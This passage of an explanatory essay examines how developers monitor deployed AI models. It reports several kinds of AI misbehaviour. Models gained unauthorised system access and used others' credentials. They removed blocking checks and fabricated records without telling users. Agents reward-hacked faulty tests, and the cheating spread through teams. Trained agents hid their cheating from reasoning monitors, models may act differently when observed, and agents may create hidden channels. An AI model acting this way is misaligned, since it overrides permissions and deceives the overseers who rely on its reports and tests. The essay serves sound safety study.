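The framework is useful mainly because it includes options short of shutting a model down. Companies that depend on a model may have no substitute ready, so a developer whose only option is to shut it down may hesitate too long. O'Brien and colleagues also recommend agreeing with customers in advance on possible restrictions.

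Their invented example also shows that a response can come too late to prevent harm. A company lets its customers send more requests per hour, which suddenly makes autonomous agents practical. Journalists discover that a political group has used such agents to destabilise a small country. The company restores the old limit under its prepared plan, exempting safety-critical customers such as emergency services, but the campaign has already happened.

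Responses to real incidents have since gone beyond restricting a released product. Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in several cybersecurity tests, three of which involved a misconfigured environment at an outside evaluator. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes changes to the company's containment and monitoring, and new practices for outside evaluators. Anthropic attributes the incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to the models' willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. Better containment should help with the first problem immediately, but the second probably requires changes to training.

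### Slow harms to users and society

Grading each conversation separately cannot detect some harms that build up over many conversations. A student who asks a chatbot for help with every essay may gradually lose the ability to write alone, even though each request is harmless and each answer is good.

Developers can look for such effects by following the same users over time. Anthropic did this with 2,000 Claude users, and Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the results in *AI #197*. Users' sense of their own capabilities fell slightly over six months, particularly among young adults. How much they used Claude had no discernible link with their wellbeing.

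This is mildly reassuring about large effects on typical users. But the study was observational, so the fall could have a cause unrelated to Claude, and people who use Claude differ from the general population. A trial that asked randomly chosen volunteers to stop using chatbots for a few months would give better evidence, if enough of them actually stopped.

Follow-up studies are also too small to find rare harms. If a chatbot with a billion users seriously harmed one in 10,000, it would harm 100,000 people, yet a study of 2,000 users would have only an 18% chance of including any of them. Researchers could instead use clinics, for example, to find people who have already come to harm, and then ask about their use of AI.

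Effects across society are even harder to monitor. If millions of job applicants use the same model, their letters may become so similar that employers stop reading them, even though each letter is good. Rao and colleagues limited their review to monitoring an AI system and the components it directly interacts with, and left out social indicators and economic trends. That makes the work manageable, but someone else then has to watch for these effects. Surveys and labour statistics can help, but AI's contribution is hard to isolate when nearly everyone is exposed to it and many other things are changing.

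### Behaviour that spreads between agents

When AI agents work in teams, one agent's misbehaviour can affect what the others do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code always failed. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. Writing code merely to pass the test counted as cheating, and the instructions prohibited it.

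When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that the automatic check had accepted.

Only part of that difference came from the teammate. The team instructions also said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 30 of 68 agents working alone (44%) cheated when given that sentence. When only the number of accepted cheats in the record varied, a single one raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for the main model tested and from 17% to 58% for another. However, Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

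Detecting a cheat did not stop others from copying it. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat cheated anyway. Vaid also placed one persistent cheater in networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

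A grader could find each of these cheats in the agent's own log, but could not tell from the separate logs that one cheat had led to another. A developer who used data on agents working alone to forecast the failure rate would be wrong by a factor of about 13.

To detect the spread, the developer needs records of which agents saw which work. It could then compare agents that had seen a cheat with those that had not, as Vaid did. The comparison would be less clear in real use, because agents that share files often share a task too, and the same flaw could lead each of them to cheat independently.

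It is uncertain how far this applies outside the laboratory. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. However, in a different experiment, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had not.

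The Hugging Face incident suggests that something similar can happen without anyone planting a cheat. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that around 1,200 OpenAI agents worked together to cheat on the tests. But the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that it is not yet clear how strongly the cheating spread between agents. Agents were unlikely to find their shared message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so those that read it may have been the most inclined to cheat anyway.

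Linked records also took a lot of work to analyze in that investigation. The outside investigators considered manual analysis completely infeasible in the time they had, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved. They noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have detected any.

Agents can both complicate detection and help with it. Google DeepMind gave 100 agents a set of mathematical problems and a shared message board. *AI agents cheat, can they also catch cheaters?* in The Indian Express reports that some agents found a way to cheat within an hour and the method spread, but others audited the false proofs and warned their peers. The researchers recommend giving agents communication channels that people can monitor, because agents without such channels may create hidden ones. In Vaid's networks, warnings from honest agents kept cheating to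 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without warnings. Warnings were much less effective once the automatic check had accepted a cheat, so a developer would have to act on them quickly.

### Behaviour under observation

A model may act differently when it infers that it is being observed. OpenAI acknowledges in *How we measure alignment* that its tests may therefore overstate or understate misbehaviour in real use.

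One response is to monitor the model's internal activity as well as what it writes. Anthropic's researchers expect monitors that read only outputs and written reasoning to become less effective as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). They are therefore developing monitors that inspect internal activity directly, but do not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

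The simplest such monitor is a probe, a detector trained to recognise one idea in the model's internal activity. Vaid trained one on a small open-weight model to detect statements that cheating was allowed. On a scale from 0 (working alone) to 1 (told that cheating was allowed), agents scored 0.49 after seeing an accepted cheat and 0.35 after seeing the same cheat without a label, although the confidence intervals overlapped. A probe can provide evidence about why an agent cheated, but someone first has to decide which idea to look for.

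*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a newer method that avoids that step by training two language models together. One describes a piece of internal activity in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. A close reconstruction means the description preserved much of the information. The method could help find failures that nobody has listed, but a close reconstruction does not guarantee that the words mean what a human reader thinks they mean.

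### New abilities and past data

Suppose a chatbot without access to email completes a billion turns and never sends a private message to the wrong person. By the rule of three, the rate of this failure is below 3 per billion. If the developer then connects the chatbot to users' email, they can't use that figure to predict the new failure rate, because the failure was impossible in all of those turns.

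A released model can gain abilities without any change to the model itself. O'Brien and colleagues point out that other people may connect it to new tools, build agents around it or find better ways to prompt it. Ziosi and colleagues note that frameworks for anticipating misuse are still immature for systems whose abilities depend on such tools and techniques. A developer should therefore treat a major new tool like a new model, with its own baseline and staged release, but it can do this only for tools it knows about.

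Testing can also search for failures that have not yet appeared in real use. OpenAI gives AI auditors large amounts of computing power to change a model's tasks and surroundings, observe what it does and adapt the next attempt. They have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and inventing replacement records without telling the user. This is a better way to look for a severe failure than waiting for it to appear in the logs, although the auditors may miss it too. How often they trigger a failure also does not show how often it would occur in real use.

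### Measures that become targets

A monitor loses value when a developer also uses it in training, as user ratings did in the GPT-4o case. In research that Vaid cites, a monitor that read models' reasoning could detect cheating on coding tasks. After researchers made the monitor's output part of the training reward, heavily trained agents kept cheating but their written reasoning no longer revealed it, so the monitor would have wrongly indicated an improvement.

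A developer that repeatedly adjusts training until a monitor raises fewer alarms is also indirectly selecting models that the monitor doesn't flag, whether or not they misbehave less. Staff whose bonuses depend on a low failure rate have a reason to define failures narrowly.

A partial remedy is to keep some measures out of both training and staff targets. Suppose the grader used in training records a fall from 200 to 50 failures per 100,000 turns, while a separate grader records a fall from 200 to 180. Most of the apparent improvement is then probably specific to the first grader. The drawback is that the developer can't train on its most reliable measure, which is the one it would most like to improve. The separate measure also gradually loses its independence if the developer keeps using it to choose between models.

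### Models that nobody can recall

The developer of an open-weight model has no logs from other people's copies and cannot withdraw them. O'Brien and colleagues excluded such models from their framework because the restrictions would be largely unenforceable. The developer can publish a corrected version, but anyone who prefers the old one can keep it. For these models, the delay in the formula for harm before the alarm may never end.

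The developer could offer the model only through its own service, monitor it for several months and then publish the weights. This should catch common failures in ordinary use, but it would provide little evidence about people who download the model to remove its safeguards, since nobody could download it during the trial. Companies that host open-weight models could also monitor their customers, but people who want to avoid monitoring can run the model on their own machines.

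### How much to rely on monitoring

Monitoring can reasonably be the main safeguard for the many products whose failures are minor, easy to notice and reversible. Their developers may learn more from a month of real use than from another month of tests, and few people will suffer much. The goblins in OpenAI's models are a good example of such failures. But developers need to know in advance that the failures will be minor, which is harder to establish for a general chatbot than for a tool that sorts photographs.

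Most developers of advanced models treat monitoring as one safeguard among several. OpenAI combines it with fixed tests, controlled experiments and adversarial audits. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that the right choices can make AI's risks very small. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei wants laws that require companies to assess risks before they train new frontier models or use them internally, and that let regulators block a release.

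Layered safeguards work well only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose three safeguards each miss one dangerous case in ten. If the misses are independent, only one dangerous case in 1,000 gets past all three. But if 5% of dangerous cases are of a kind that no safeguard can recognise, at least 50 in 1,000 get past. Unanticipated risks are especially likely to be of that kind, because the same people, with the same assumptions, often design all the safeguards.

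Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophic harm from reversible and irreversible threats that arise when it uses its models internally. For misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive, the report claims only that the safeguards are "somewhat likely" to do so. Anthropic therefore also has to argue that such misalignment is very unlikely to exist, based partly on its experience with earlier models. But OpenAI warns that evidence from one generation of models may not be enough for the next.

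Critics consider such safeguards insufficient for the most powerful systems. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that they solve most problems with today's models but calls even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" as the company races to build superintelligence. A stricter position is that monitoring can never justify releasing a system whose worst failure is irreversible.

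Taken literally, that position would rule out too much. A death is irreversible, yet societies allow drugs and cars that sometimes kill people. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) draws a more useful distinction between disasters, however severe, from which civilisation could recover and the permanent loss of a viable human future. It also stresses that severe disruption does not by itself show that such a loss would follow.

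For the second kind of failure, the strict position is right that a clean record proves little. The chatbot in the earlier examples completes a billion turns in ten days. If none of them leads to a catastrophe, the rule of three still allows a rate of up to about one every three days. To show with 95% confidence that catastrophes occur less than once a century, the developer would need 300 years without one, with no change in the system or its use. Monitoring may still reveal warning signs in time to stop a release or withdraw a model. If it finds none, the developer needs other evidence that the failure will not happen, such as strict limits on what the system can do.
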